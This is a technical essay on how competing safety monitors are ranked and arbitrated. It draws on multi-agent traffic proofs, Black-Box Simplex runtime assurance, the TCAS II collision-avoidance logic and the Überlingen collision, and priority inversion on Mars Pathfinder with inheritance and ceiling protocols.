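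A car's conflict cluster consists of the cars it has sent requests to or received requests from. Each car has a token count, which rises by one at every step in which the car makes no forward progress and resets to zero when the car progresses. The car with the most tokens in its cluster wins, and identity numbers break ties.

For example, suppose a red car has to move into a blue car's lane to make its turn. The red car has four tokens, one for each step it has gone without progress, and the blue car has one. The red car sends a request and wins because it has more tokens, so the blue car brakes as hard as it can. The red car then changes lanes if a final safety check allows it, and its token count returns to zero. If the blue car had held more tokens, it would have continued straight and the red car would have stayed in its lane.

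When clusters overlap, a cluster may have no winner. If the red car loses to the blue car, and the blue car loses to a green car in a different dispute, neither the red car nor the blue car is allowed to change lanes. This wastes a step but is safe.

### Safe in all traffic, progress in sparse traffic

Cai and colleagues prove safety with three statements. *P* means that every car has its own grid point and a safe fallback. *I* means that every car chooses an action that causes no collision and leaves every car's fallback safe. *Q* means that no two cars occupy the same grid point during the step. They show that *P* at one step implies *I*, and that *I* implies both *Q* and *P* at the next step. So if *P* is true at the start, the cars never collide.

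Most of the work is in showing that *P* implies *I*, which they do separately for each position another car can be in:

- **Ahead:** the car checks that its action would leave it enough room to brake.
- **Behind:** the following car has already left enough room, so the car in front can brake as hard as possible without endangering it.
- **Level:** both cars act at once, so checking the other's position is not enough. The conflict requests ensure that at most one of them changes lanes into the disputed space.
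- **On another street:** the traffic lights and the rules for turning keep the cars apart.

This argument does not depend on the number of cars, so it holds in traffic of any density. But it assumes that messages never fail, sensing is perfect and every car follows the protocol.

Progress needs a further condition, because the streets form loops. If cars fill a loop and each waits for the one ahead, none can move. Cai and colleagues rule this out by requiring *N* < *M* − 1, where *N* is the number of cars in the network and *M* is the number of grid points in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. The loop then always has a gap. The car behind the gap moves into it, which leaves a gap for the next car, and so on round the loop.

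They then show by induction that every car eventually moves forward. The car at the front of a street gets a green light sooner or later, and the cars behind it follow. A car waiting to change lanes gains a token at each step. Rivals that move forward go back to zero, as do cars that have just moved into their places, so the waiting car eventually has the most tokens. The lights also have to stay red long enough for approaching cars to slow down and let it in.

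This density condition is strict. If the smallest loop has 40 grid points, the proof covers at most 38 cars in the entire network, however large it is. Cai and colleagues describe the bound as conservative because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of cars and destinations.

They also simulated a straight road, a grid of small city blocks and a grid of large ones, with 100 trials of 250 steps on each. There were no collisions or deadlocks, even though there were more cars than the proof allows. By the end of the trials, an average of 77 per cent of cars had reached their destinations on the straight road, 36 per cent on the small blocks and 43 per cent on the large ones. New cars kept entering throughout, so some of the unfinished journeys had only just begun, and the averages do not show the longest time any car waited. The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), still guarantees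 progress only in sparse traffic, but it adds a way to assign blame.

The safety argument carries over to the warehouse better than the progress argument does. Robots following one another through the aisle are much like cars in a lane. But each lane in the model has one legal direction, and cars never reverse, so A and B could not meet head-on. A designer who wanted to use the proofs would need the equivalent of traffic lights at the two ends of the aisle. The warehouse also differs from the model in that messages can be lost. A robot that brakes whenever it receives no message keeps its fallback, but it may then wait much longer than one would expect from the token counts.

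### Storing a plan that has passed the check

Maximal braking is easy to calculate and to verify. Some agents need a more complicated fallback, and its software may be as hard to trust as the software it is supposed to replace. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, deal with this by checking each fallback plan while the system is running. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under computer control.)

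The older Simplex architecture has an advanced controller, which engineers do not trust, and a simple backup controller, which they have verified in advance. A decision module switches to the backup when the advanced controller is about to cause trouble. In the black-box version, neither controller has to be correct. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of commands that is meant to keep the system safe afterwards.
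3. The decision module simulates the entire plan, using a model of the machines.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

A plan passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe during the plan and would remain safe if it then repeated the last command forever. For a parked robot, the last command might be to stay still. The invariant is that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. This holds at the start if the designer supplies such a plan, and it continues to hold because the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. Bad controllers can therefore make the system useless but not unsafe, as long as the model is accurate and the check is correct.

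The simplest version for a group of agents accepts or rejects one joint plan, so if two robots are about to collide, the whole group returns to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues improve on this with command blending. When a new joint plan fails, the module returns one robot at a time to its part of the stored plan, checking again after each change, until the mixed plan passes. In the worst case, every robot returns to the stored plan, which is already known to be safe.

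The robot that returns to its stored plan yields to the other, so choosing which robot returns is a form of arbitration. Sheikhi and colleagues choose one of the two robots about to collide, but they note that any choice is safe. A designer can therefore rank the robots by any criterion, such as hazard or waiting time, without redoing the safety proof. The ranking affects only which robots make progress.

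In simulated tests of the method, robots started on the edge of a circle and had to reach the opposite side. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two future paths crossed, so the module rejected it and used the stored plan. In one run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other, above the required minimum of 1.7.

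In repeated runs of 200 steps, blending raised the share of robots that reached their targets or came close from 42 to 100 per cent with 11 robots, from 0 to 94 per cent with 13, and from 0 to 59 per cent with 16. Without blending, the whole group would retreat from the circle, return to the advanced controller, and retreat again a few steps later. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock.

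A second set of simulations used F-16 aircraft on crossing paths. The backup controller consisted of collision-avoidance neural networks designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Adding the decision module, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in an unprogrammed pattern resembling a roundabout.

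The method needs fast simulation. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, one laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, so a real system would need more computing power or would often fall back on its stored plan. The joint check also needs one module that has every agent's plan and can command all the agents. A single operator can arrange that for its fleet, but competing companies would first have to agree on who runs the module for their robots.

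### When stopping is not safe

Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a group of them could fall back on flying in circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. At 807 feet per second, the speed in their simulations, an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second flies a circle about 31,000 feet across, and the monitor has to keep that airspace free before the aircraft needs it. "For ever" in the proof means only until the fuel runs low, so the designer also has to add a landing plan and start it in time.

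A car can stop, but a stopped car may be a hazard, as has happened with robotaxis on public streets. In the model of Cai and colleagues, braking to a stop is safe because every following car has kept its distance, but human drivers often follow too closely. Under their definition, a car is also not blamed for a collision that happens during its fallback. This helps decide responsibility but does not protect the passengers.

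Sheikhi and colleagues suggest pulling over as a car's safe plan, but this needs a gap in the next lane and somewhere to stop. The fallback may therefore conflict with another car's monitor, so the designer has to include it in the arbitration. On a bridge with no hard shoulder, the car may have to choose between stopping in its lane and driving on to the far side. If it would have to drive on, its monitor should treat the bridge like the aisle and check before entering that the car can get across.

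Blocking a software agent's action is a safe default for any rule that concerns only what the agent does. But blocking can still cause harm, because the rest of the world continues while the agent waits. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new database. It has switched the doctors' screens to the new database and copied half of the records when a higher-ranked monitor requires it to yield. If it stops there, doctors will see no prescriptions for patients whose records haven't been copied, even though the agent has taken no forbidden action.

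The agent needs a fallback other than waiting. It could switch the screens back to the old database, as long as that is still complete and up to date. Copying and checking all the records before switching the screens would be better, because the agent could then pause at any point during the copying. Arbitration has to finish before the agent takes any step that can't be undone, such as sending a payment or an email.

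If several agents make a change together, their fallbacks must also be compatible. Suppose one agent takes money out of an account and another pays it into a different one. If only the second agent yields, the money is missing from both accounts. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that command blending may not suit all-or-nothing tasks, because it lets some agents continue while others fall back. For such tasks, the monitor should either make all the agents yield or let them all proceed.

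## Ranking by identity number: the record of aircraft collision avoidance

Two airliners on a collision course cannot stop and wait, so each needs an escape manoeuvre compatible with the other's. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If the two aircraft choose incompatible directions, the choice of the aircraft with the lower identity number stands. TCAS II is the best-documented priority scheme between safety systems on separate vehicles. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, and its public record includes accident reports, radar studies and simulations.

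Engineers wrote TCAS II's rules by hand, so it is not AI. It also has less control than a warehouse robot's monitor, which can apply the brakes directly. Pilots normally switch off the autopilot and carry out the resolution advisory themselves, although on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with an identity and usually an altitude. It then estimates the time to the closest approach, roughly by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), published by Europe's air traffic management organisation, pilots typically get an advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. (ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system, is the international name for the standard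 that TCAS II meets.)

Pilots should start to respond within 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of *g* until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who does this from level flight moves the aircraft about 700 feet in 35 seconds, but only about 200 feet in 15. That leaves little time to recover if the first choice of direction is wrong.

Suppose a northbound and a westbound aircraft are converging at the same altitude, and the northbound aircraft's unit identifies the threat first. It has received no message from the other unit, so it selects whichever direction suits the geometry, say a climb. It then transmits a restriction that amounts to "do not pass above me", and repeats it at least once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. When the westbound unit identifies the threat a moment later, it has already received the restriction, so it selects a descent.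 Each unit then independently selects how strong a manoeuvre to request.

EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a slightly misleading word for this, because the units do not negotiate. One transmits its intended manoeuvre and the other complies. In most of these encounters, the order of detection determines which unit does which, and the identity numbers do not affect the first choice.

Identity numbers matter when both units identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. Each aircraft's transponder transmits its 24-bit address. The aircraft with the lower address is the "master" and keeps its choice. The other detects the clash and reverses its own advisory, which it can do on the next cycle, about a second later.

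There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible addresses, so every aircraft can have its own. Since both units also read the same two numbers, the ranking has no ties, cycles or disagreements.

Most encounters do not need a ranking. In EUROCONTROL's monitoring data, both aircraft received an advisory in only about 16 per cent of cases. Often, one aircraft is climbing or descending towards another in level flight and receives an advisory first. If its pilots respond promptly, the level aircraft never needs one.

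With three or more aircraft, each pair coordinates separately. A unit facing several threats looks for one manoeuvre that takes it above or below all of them, or a path that passes above some and below others. Such encounters account for less than 1 per cent of advisories, so there is far less operational evidence about groups than about pairs.

No ranking can help if one of the two parties has not detected the conflict, so the scheme also depends on each aircraft detecting the other. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's unit could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own unit had automatically gone into standby.

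### When the lower-ranked aircraft is right

The first choice of direction can become wrong, most obviously when one crew does the opposite of what its advisory requires. TCAS II version 7.0, approved in 1997, was the first version to allow a reversal when both aircraft had the system. In a reversal, the system orders the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending one to climb.

Only the master could start a reversal. The other aircraft could reverse only to stay compatible with a change the master had already made. This restriction helps prevent a livelock, which might occur if both units could change the plan. But it also assigns the authority to correct a mistake by identity number, which has nothing to do with which aircraft can detect the mistake.

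*SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), from EUROCONTROL's Safety Issue Rectification project to repair the reversal logic, describes the consequence. Tracking errors and other differences may give the two units different pictures of the same encounter. Sometimes the unit with the higher address calculates that a reversal is necessary and the master does not. The higher-address unit cannot act on its calculation, so both aircraft keep their original advisories.

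This problem differs from priority inversion because the ranking works as its designers intended. The warehouse equivalent would be a rule that only robot A may change the order of passage, even when robot B can detect that A has stalled at the entrance.

In the typical dangerous encounter, two aircraft are at the same altitude. The first receives an advisory to climb and the second an advisory to descend. At almost the same time, an air traffic controller tells the first aircraft to descend, and its crew obeys the controller. Both aircraft then descend towards the same point. Unless something changes, the second crew increases the danger by following its advisory.

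Chabert estimates that an aircraft in European airspace could expect 4.7 encounters per million flight hours in which the other aircraft manoeuvred against its advisory and the reversal came late. That is about one every 213,000 flight hours, which is rare for any one aircraft but not across all European traffic.

One such encounter took place over Belgium in July 2001. An aircraft that should have levelled off at 27,000 feet kept climbing towards another at 28,000. TCAS II told the first aircraft to climb and the second to descend, but the first crew descended. When Chabert's team simulated the encounter from radar data, the reversal came one second before the closest approach, too late to help. The aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically.

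A more serious case had occurred over Japan in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying a total of 677 people nearly collided. The 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and disregarded a climb advisory, while the DC-10's crew followed a descend advisory. Both crews saw the danger at the last moment and swerved in time to avoid a collision, but the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747. Both aircraft had the older version 6.04a, which did not allow reversals between two equipped aircraft.

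### The last fifty seconds at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. Both aircraft had TCAS II version 7.0, were flying at 36,000 feet, and were under the same controller in Zurich.

The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders and radio recordings. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), converted into seconds before the collision.

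| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot begins to descend, and at the same moment TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot begins it about two seconds later |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb order, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
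| 30 | The pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes forward again, and the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | The copilot remarks on the traffic |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
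| 2 | | The pilot pushes the controls fully forward |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than a minute before the collision and had been trying to work out its position. The controller then told them the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was at their ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. The copilot who twice pointed out the climb order was sitting behind the commander and had no official duties on that flight.

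### Controller or onboard advisory?

The first priority failure was between the controller and TCAS. The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

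The crews had no consistent ranking to follow. International rules required pilots to avoid manoeuvres against an advisory, but also left them free to use their best judgement in resolving a conflict. The manufacturer's guide said that pilots must follow an advisory, yet it described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. According to the Tupolev's flight manual, correctly following the controller's instructions and keeping a visual lookout were together the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS was an additional instrument.

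The Boeing operator had based its training on US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, which the BFU judged clear and unambiguous. The two crews therefore entered the encounter with different ideas about which authority ranked higher. Two robots that each calculate their own order of precedence can disagree in the same way, but here the disagreement was in the manuals and training.

The controller could not settle it, because TCAS did not automatically send its advisories to the ground. Controllers were supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory, but the Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after it began. The report overlapped with a call from another aircraft, and the controller did not take it in. Requiring one authority to give way is of little use if it does not know that the other has acted.

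The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against its advisory. The systemic causes included the incomplete and contradictory rules on TCAS and the management of the Zurich control centre. For years, the centre had tolerated one controller resting during quiet night hours while the other worked alone.

That night, the lone controller was handling traffic at two workstations whose radar screens were set to different scales. Maintenance had disabled the visual alarm for converging aircraft and the main telephone system. A delayed Airbus A320 was approaching Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller spent time trying to reach the airport by phone. During the last 48 seconds, controllers in Karlsruhe called Zurich three times and got no answer. The BFU concluded that the controller could have separated the aircraft before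 TCAS became involved if the visual alarm had been working. The priority conflict was dangerous because several earlier protections had failed.

Under the present rule, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. But EUROCONTROL lists stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings as taking precedence over it.

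The equipment enforces part of this order. When a ground proximity or wind shear warning sounds, the collision avoidance system withdraws any active advisory and issues no new ones until 10 seconds after the warning ends. It also issues no advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. The other aircraft can still receive an advisory, but without coordination, so its crew has to make the avoidance maneuver. Airliners have a fixed order for ground and air collision warnings, while engineers were still studying what the order should be for the F-16.

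### Why no reversal came

The second priority failure was inside TCAS. For more than half a minute, both aircraft descended towards the same point, and neither TCAS unit reversed its advisory. Chabert writes that TCAS worked according to its specification but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. The BFU did not list the missing reversal among the causes.

The address rule was one of three features of version 7.0 that could each prevent a reversal in this kind of encounter. Another allowed a reversal from descent to climb only if the aircraft was already at least 100 feet above the other. Two aircraft that start at the same altitude and descend at similar rates may stay within 100 feet of each other vertically until they meet. In one simulated encounter, the reversal came two seconds after the closest approach because the aircraft had not been far enough apart vertically until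 then.

The remaining feature was that a unit always assumed its own crew was complying with its advisory, even when its own instruments showed the aircraft going the other way. Before reversing an advisory, the unit used this assumption to predict how far apart the aircraft would be if the advisory stayed in place. A unit ordering a climb could therefore predict a comfortable separation while its aircraft descended.

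Chabert writes that the first proposed repair could have made a reversal possible at Überlingen. That repair worked only if the disobeying aircraft had the lower address, so the Tupolev, which disobeyed, was probably the master. If so, the Tupolev's unit could start a reversal, but its logic relied on the false assumption that its crew was climbing. The Boeing's unit could not start one, although it could track the Tupolev's descent and its own crew was complying, as its logic assumed.

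### Repairing the logic without removing the rank

Engineers had identified the fault in early 2000 and proposed the first repair that year, two years before the Überlingen collision. The repair let a unit detect that its own aircraft was manoeuvring against its advisory. But if the disobeying aircraft had the higher address, its unit still could not start a reversal, so the repair could help in only half of the cases.

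Chabert's team rejected the obvious solution, abolishing the address rule, because it would have been a major change to the logic and might not have worked with the versions already in service. Any new unit had to coordinate with old units that would still apply the address rule. A designer of a priority scheme for robots from several manufacturers can expect the same difficulty, since a poor ranking rule is hard to withdraw once other machines rely on it.

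The revised fix keeps the ranking but gives the master two ways to detect that the plan has failed, one for when its own crew is disobeying and one for when the other crew is.

The master can use the predicted vertical distance at closest approach to detect that the other crew is disobeying. It makes this check when the aircraft are less than 600 feet apart vertically and both are climbing, or both descending, at more than 1,000 feet per minute. To allow for uncertainty in the other aircraft's vertical speed, it uses the most pessimistic value. If the predicted distance is less than 120 feet in at least two of the last three cycles, the master checks two more conditions before reversing the advisory. The existing advisory must give too little separation, and the reversed one must put the aircraft on the correct sides of each other.

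The master checks whether its own crew is obeying by comparing the aircraft's actual vertical speed with its advisory. An aircraft that has a climb advisory but is descending at more than 1,200 feet per minute counts as disobeying. The master then predicts what will happen if the descent continues, instead of assuming that the crew will comply. If the two aircraft would come within 120 feet of each other vertically, the master can reverse the advisories. The disobeying crew's advisory then matches what it is already doing, and the obedient crew is told to change direction.

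Under the revised logic, the higher-address unit still cannot start a reversal, but it no longer has to, because the master can recognise both kinds of disobedience itself. The revised logic also drops the old 100-foot requirement. In the simulated encounter where the reversal had come two seconds too late, it now came 22 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft passed more than 1,200 feet apart.

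Reversing an advisory can also be dangerous. Chabert describes simulated encounters in which both pilots obeyed perfectly and the reversal brought the aircraft too close. In one, the reversal came 6 seconds after the first advisory and 8 seconds before the closest approach, while one aircraft was still accelerating to follow its original advisory. The aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically. Without the reversal, they would have been more than 400 feet apart.

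The revised logic therefore blocks a reversal in this kind of encounter if the crew has not had time to follow the first advisory and too little time remains to follow a new one. For the head-on descent or climb, it allows a reversal only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. Robots that can change their order of precedence need similar limits, based on how long they take to brake and reverse.

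### What the repair achieved

Chabert's team measured the effect with risk ratios, which divide the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision here means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 11 per cent means that, for every 100 near collisions that would have happened without the system, 11 happen with it, including any that the system itself causes.

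The team used two large sets of artificial encounters. One came from an international standard model that represents no real airspace but tests the reversal logic severely. The other was based on British and French radar data. The results below are for aircraft that report altitude in 25-foot steps.

| Encounter model and pilots | Old logic on both aircraft | Revised logic on one | Revised logic on both |
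|---|---|---|---|
| International model, one pilot ignores advisories | 11.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| European model, one pilot ignores advisories | 19.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| International model, both pilots comply | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| European model, both pilots comply | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The repair cut the risk ratio by 36 per cent in the international model, but by only about 12 per cent in the more realistic one, which contains fewer encounters that need a reversal. It helped even when only one aircraft had it, which matters because fleets take years to upgrade. These figures assume perfect tracking and that the pilots who respond do so in the standard way.

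One combination of pilots became slightly riskier in the European model. When a pilot who ignored advisories met an "aggressive" one who climbed or descended at 3,700 feet per minute and was slow to reverse, the risk ratio rose from 8.8 to 9.0 per cent, and from 9.9 to 10.6 per cent when aircraft reported altitude in 100-foot steps. Only two encounters caused the first increase and five the second, but they show that a late change of orders can increase risk when the vehicle is already moving fast in the original direction.

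In the table's European model, persuading the disobedient pilot to comply would lower the risk ratio from 19.0 to 2.3 per cent, while improving the reversal logic lowers it only to 16.8 per cent. Better reversal logic is still worth having, but it reduces risk much less than getting both sides to carry out the plan.

### Version 7.1 and its successor

The repair became part of TCAS II version 7.1, whose standard appeared in June 2008. European rules required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all aircraft covered by the mandate from December 2015, more than fifteen years after engineers identified the problem. In the five years after Überlingen, monitoring in European airspace found eight more encounters of the same type.

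The FAA stresses in its booklet on version 7.1 that pilots manoeuvred against their advisories in both the Japanese and the German cases. Version 7.1 also changed the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off", because pilots had sometimes responded to the old phrase by climbing or descending faster when it required them to reduce their vertical speed. A study of French airspace found 15 opposite responses to initial advisories of this kind in 2004 and 2005. An order to yield has to make clear what the yielding party should do. The same applies when a remote operator receives a robot's request to back out.

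A newer system, ACAS Xa, has been approved for European airspace since March 2025. Its designers replaced many of the handwritten rules with a table that scores possible actions, computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft and looks up the best advisory. Researchers have also applied formal verification to the ACAS X family.

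ACAS Xa keeps the address rule. The aircraft with the lower address may start one reversal for each intruder in an encounter, and the other must follow. The higher-address aircraft may now reverse its own advisory, but only if the lower-address one has not yet issued any. In rare cases, this can produce two reversals in one encounter. International standards also require every system to monitor whether its own aircraft is complying and to stop assuming compliance when it is not.

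Ranking by address suits aircraft with similar abilities. EUROCONTROL describes TCAS II and ACAS Xa aircraft as "peers" because they can climb at 2,500 feet per minute and exchange the same coordination messages. Future systems may be installed on aircraft that climb more slowly or lack the same radio equipment. ACAS Xa can therefore exchange information about each aircraft's capabilities, including a notice that it is not a peer.

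The interoperability standard ED-264 has "senior" and "junior" ranks for collision avoidance systems. Unlike an arbitrary address, a rank based on the type of system can give the choice of manoeuvre to the aircraft with fewer options. But it needs a rule for every pairing, including pairs of equal rank. Two junior systems cannot coordinate if each only responds to the other's choice, and two senior systems need a tie-breaker, such as the address, if neither ever gives way.

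### How often pilots follow the advisory

Pilots do not always comply with advisories, despite the rule that the advisory prevails. In a 2022 study based on radar data, EUROCONTROL found that pilots were correctly following 55 per cent of initial advisories 8 seconds after they began, and 54 per cent after 12 seconds. The study covered only advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and required a response, and it allowed for the time an aircraft needs to change direction.

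Among the other 45 per cent, some pilots responded too weakly or too strongly, and others did not respond or went the opposite way. A weak response in the right direction may still prevent a collision, so the compliance rate cannot simply be inserted into the risk ratios above. Still, incorrect responses are too common for the logic's designers to treat them as rare faults.

Some aircraft do not take part in arbitration. EUROCONTROL estimates that TCAS II is out of service on about 1.4 per cent of flights in core European airspace. On about another 0.6 per cent, the crew has it in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no advisories, probably by mistake in most cases. If one of these aircraft meets another with a working system, only the aircraft with the working system can receive an advisory, and its crew has to avoid the collision regardless of which aircraft has the lower address.

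## Limiting how long an urgent monitor can be blocked

A ranking determines which monitor prevails, but not how soon. An urgent monitor may have to wait because a less urgent one is already using something both need, such as a table in a computer's memory or an aisle. If nothing limits that wait, a high rank is of little use. Designers of real-time operating systems, which run programs with deadlines, have worked on this problem since 1980 and can, under certain conditions, calculate the longest possible wait in advance.

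### Three tasks and one lock

Suppose robot A's computer has one processor, which runs three tasks. The high-priority task H is the safety monitor, the medium-priority task M compresses camera images, and the low-priority task L updates a table of obstacle positions and speeds. H also reads this table, and if it did so while L was halfway through an update, it might combine an obstacle's old position with its new speed. To prevent this, a task must take a lock before using the table, and only one task can hold the lock at a time. The code that a task runs while holding a lock is called its critical section.

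An inversion can then develop as follows:

1. L takes the lock and starts to update the table.
2. H becomes ready, so the scheduler interrupts L and runs H. H asks for the lock, but L still holds it, so H has to wait.
3. M becomes ready. It outranks L and does not need the table, so the scheduler runs M.
4. L cannot release the lock until M has finished, and H cannot continue until L has released the lock.

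H has to wait for L because the table is unreliable until L finishes updating it. But H should not have to wait for M, which has a lower priority and does not use the table. Researchers call this inversion unbounded because its length depends on how long M runs and on any other medium-priority tasks that become ready, not just on how long L needs the table.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

In 1997 this kind of inversion repeatedly reset the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves (1997), who had led the spacecraft's software team, describes the fault and its repair.

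One processor controlled the spacecraft and exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second over a shared connection, the bus. The task bc_sched set up the exchanges for the next cycle and had the highest priority of the spacecraft's own tasks. The task bc_dist distributed the data from the previous cycle and had the third-highest priority. The task for the weather instruments, ASI/MET, ranked far below both, with several medium-priority tasks in between.

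Most tasks read instrument data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data through a message channel. The operating system, VxWorks, kept a list of the channels that tasks were waiting on and protected this list with a lock. The weather task took the lock, and medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. bc_dist then needed the same lock to send new weather data. It had to wait because the weather task could not release the lock while the medium-priority tasks kept running.

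The two bus tasks also served as a watchdog, since each checked in every cycle that the other had finished. When bc_sched started before bc_dist had finished, it reported an error, and the spacecraft reset its computer. The reset preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. It did not fix the cause, so the error could recur.

The flight software included a tool that recorded what each task did. Its log was too large to send to Earth, so the engineers ran the same software through the same activities in a laboratory. According to Reeves's *Priority Inversion* (1999), they took less than 18 hours to reproduce the fault, diagnose it and identify the likely repair.

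The team fixed the problem by switching on priority inheritance, a VxWorks option it had used for other locks. "We just missed it," Reeves wrote of this one. The setting applied to every lock of the same type, and the manufacturer, Wind River, had left it off to improve performance, so the team asked Wind River to analyse the side effects and tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

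The engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and they were concentrating on the landing software. The problem occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. Tests before launch used the highest data rates the team thought likely, but the real rates on Mars were higher. A designer who wants to know the longest wait has to calculate it, because tests at the expected load can miss it.

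### Inheritance and ceilings

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) defines the basic form of inheritance. A task that blocks more urgent tasks runs its critical section at the highest priority among the tasks it blocks. When L blocks H, L runs at H's priority, so M cannot interrupt it and L soon releases the lock. Inheritance also passes along a chain, so if L blocks M and M blocks H, L runs at H's priority.

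As a result, M may have to wait for L to finish its critical section, even though M outranks L and never uses the table. Sha and colleagues call this push-through blocking.

Suppose *n* less-urgent tasks could block H, using *m* different locks. Each task can block H for at most one critical section, and each lock can delay H at most once. H therefore waits for at most min(*n*, *m*) critical sections. With three less-urgent tasks and four locks, the limit is three.

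That bound assumes something else prevents deadlock, because priority inheritance does not. Suppose M takes lock Y, and H then interrupts M and takes lock X. When H requests Y, M inherits H's priority and runs until it requests X. Each task now holds the lock the other needs, and changing their priorities cannot free either one.

Even without a deadlock, H may have to wait for several tasks in succession. Suppose H needs X and then Y. L takes X, M interrupts L and takes Y, and then H arrives. H must wait for L to release X and later for M to release Y.

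The priority ceiling protocol in the same paper prevents both problems on one processor. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the most urgent task that may ever use it. A task may take a free lock only if its priority is higher than the ceiling of every lock that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task blocking it inherits its priority.

In these examples, X and Y both have H's priority as their ceiling. In the deadlock example, M holds Y when H requests X. H's priority is not higher than Y's ceiling, so H has to wait even though X is free. M can then take X, finish its work and release both locks. In the other example, L holds X when M requests Y, so M has to wait. When H arrives, L is the only task holding a lock, and H waits for one critical section.

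A task can take a lock only if neither it nor any more urgent task will ever need a lock that another task already holds, so tasks cannot end up waiting for each other in a cycle. Two less urgent tasks also cannot both hold locks that block H. The second task to take a lock would need a priority above the ceiling of the first task's lock, and that ceiling is at least as high as H's priority, so the second task would have to be more urgent than H. H is therefore blocked for at most the length of one critical section.

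This guarantee requires H to wait sometimes for a lock that nobody holds, and it requires the designer to know in advance which tasks may use each lock. The bound also holds only if a task does not pause once it has started. If it pauses *n* times, for example to wait for a sensor, less urgent tasks can block it up to *n* + 1 times.

### Calculating the longest delay

A task's response time is the time from when it becomes ready until it finishes. For tasks with fixed priorities on one processor, engineers calculate the longest response time with the formula

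*R*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ · *C*ⱼ.

Here *R*ᵢ is the longest response time of task *i*, *C*ᵢ is the most processor time it needs for one run, and *B*ᵢ is its blocking time. The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority than *i*, and *T*ⱼ is the period of task *j*, the time between the starts of successive runs. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, so ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ is the largest number of times that task *j* can delay task *i*.

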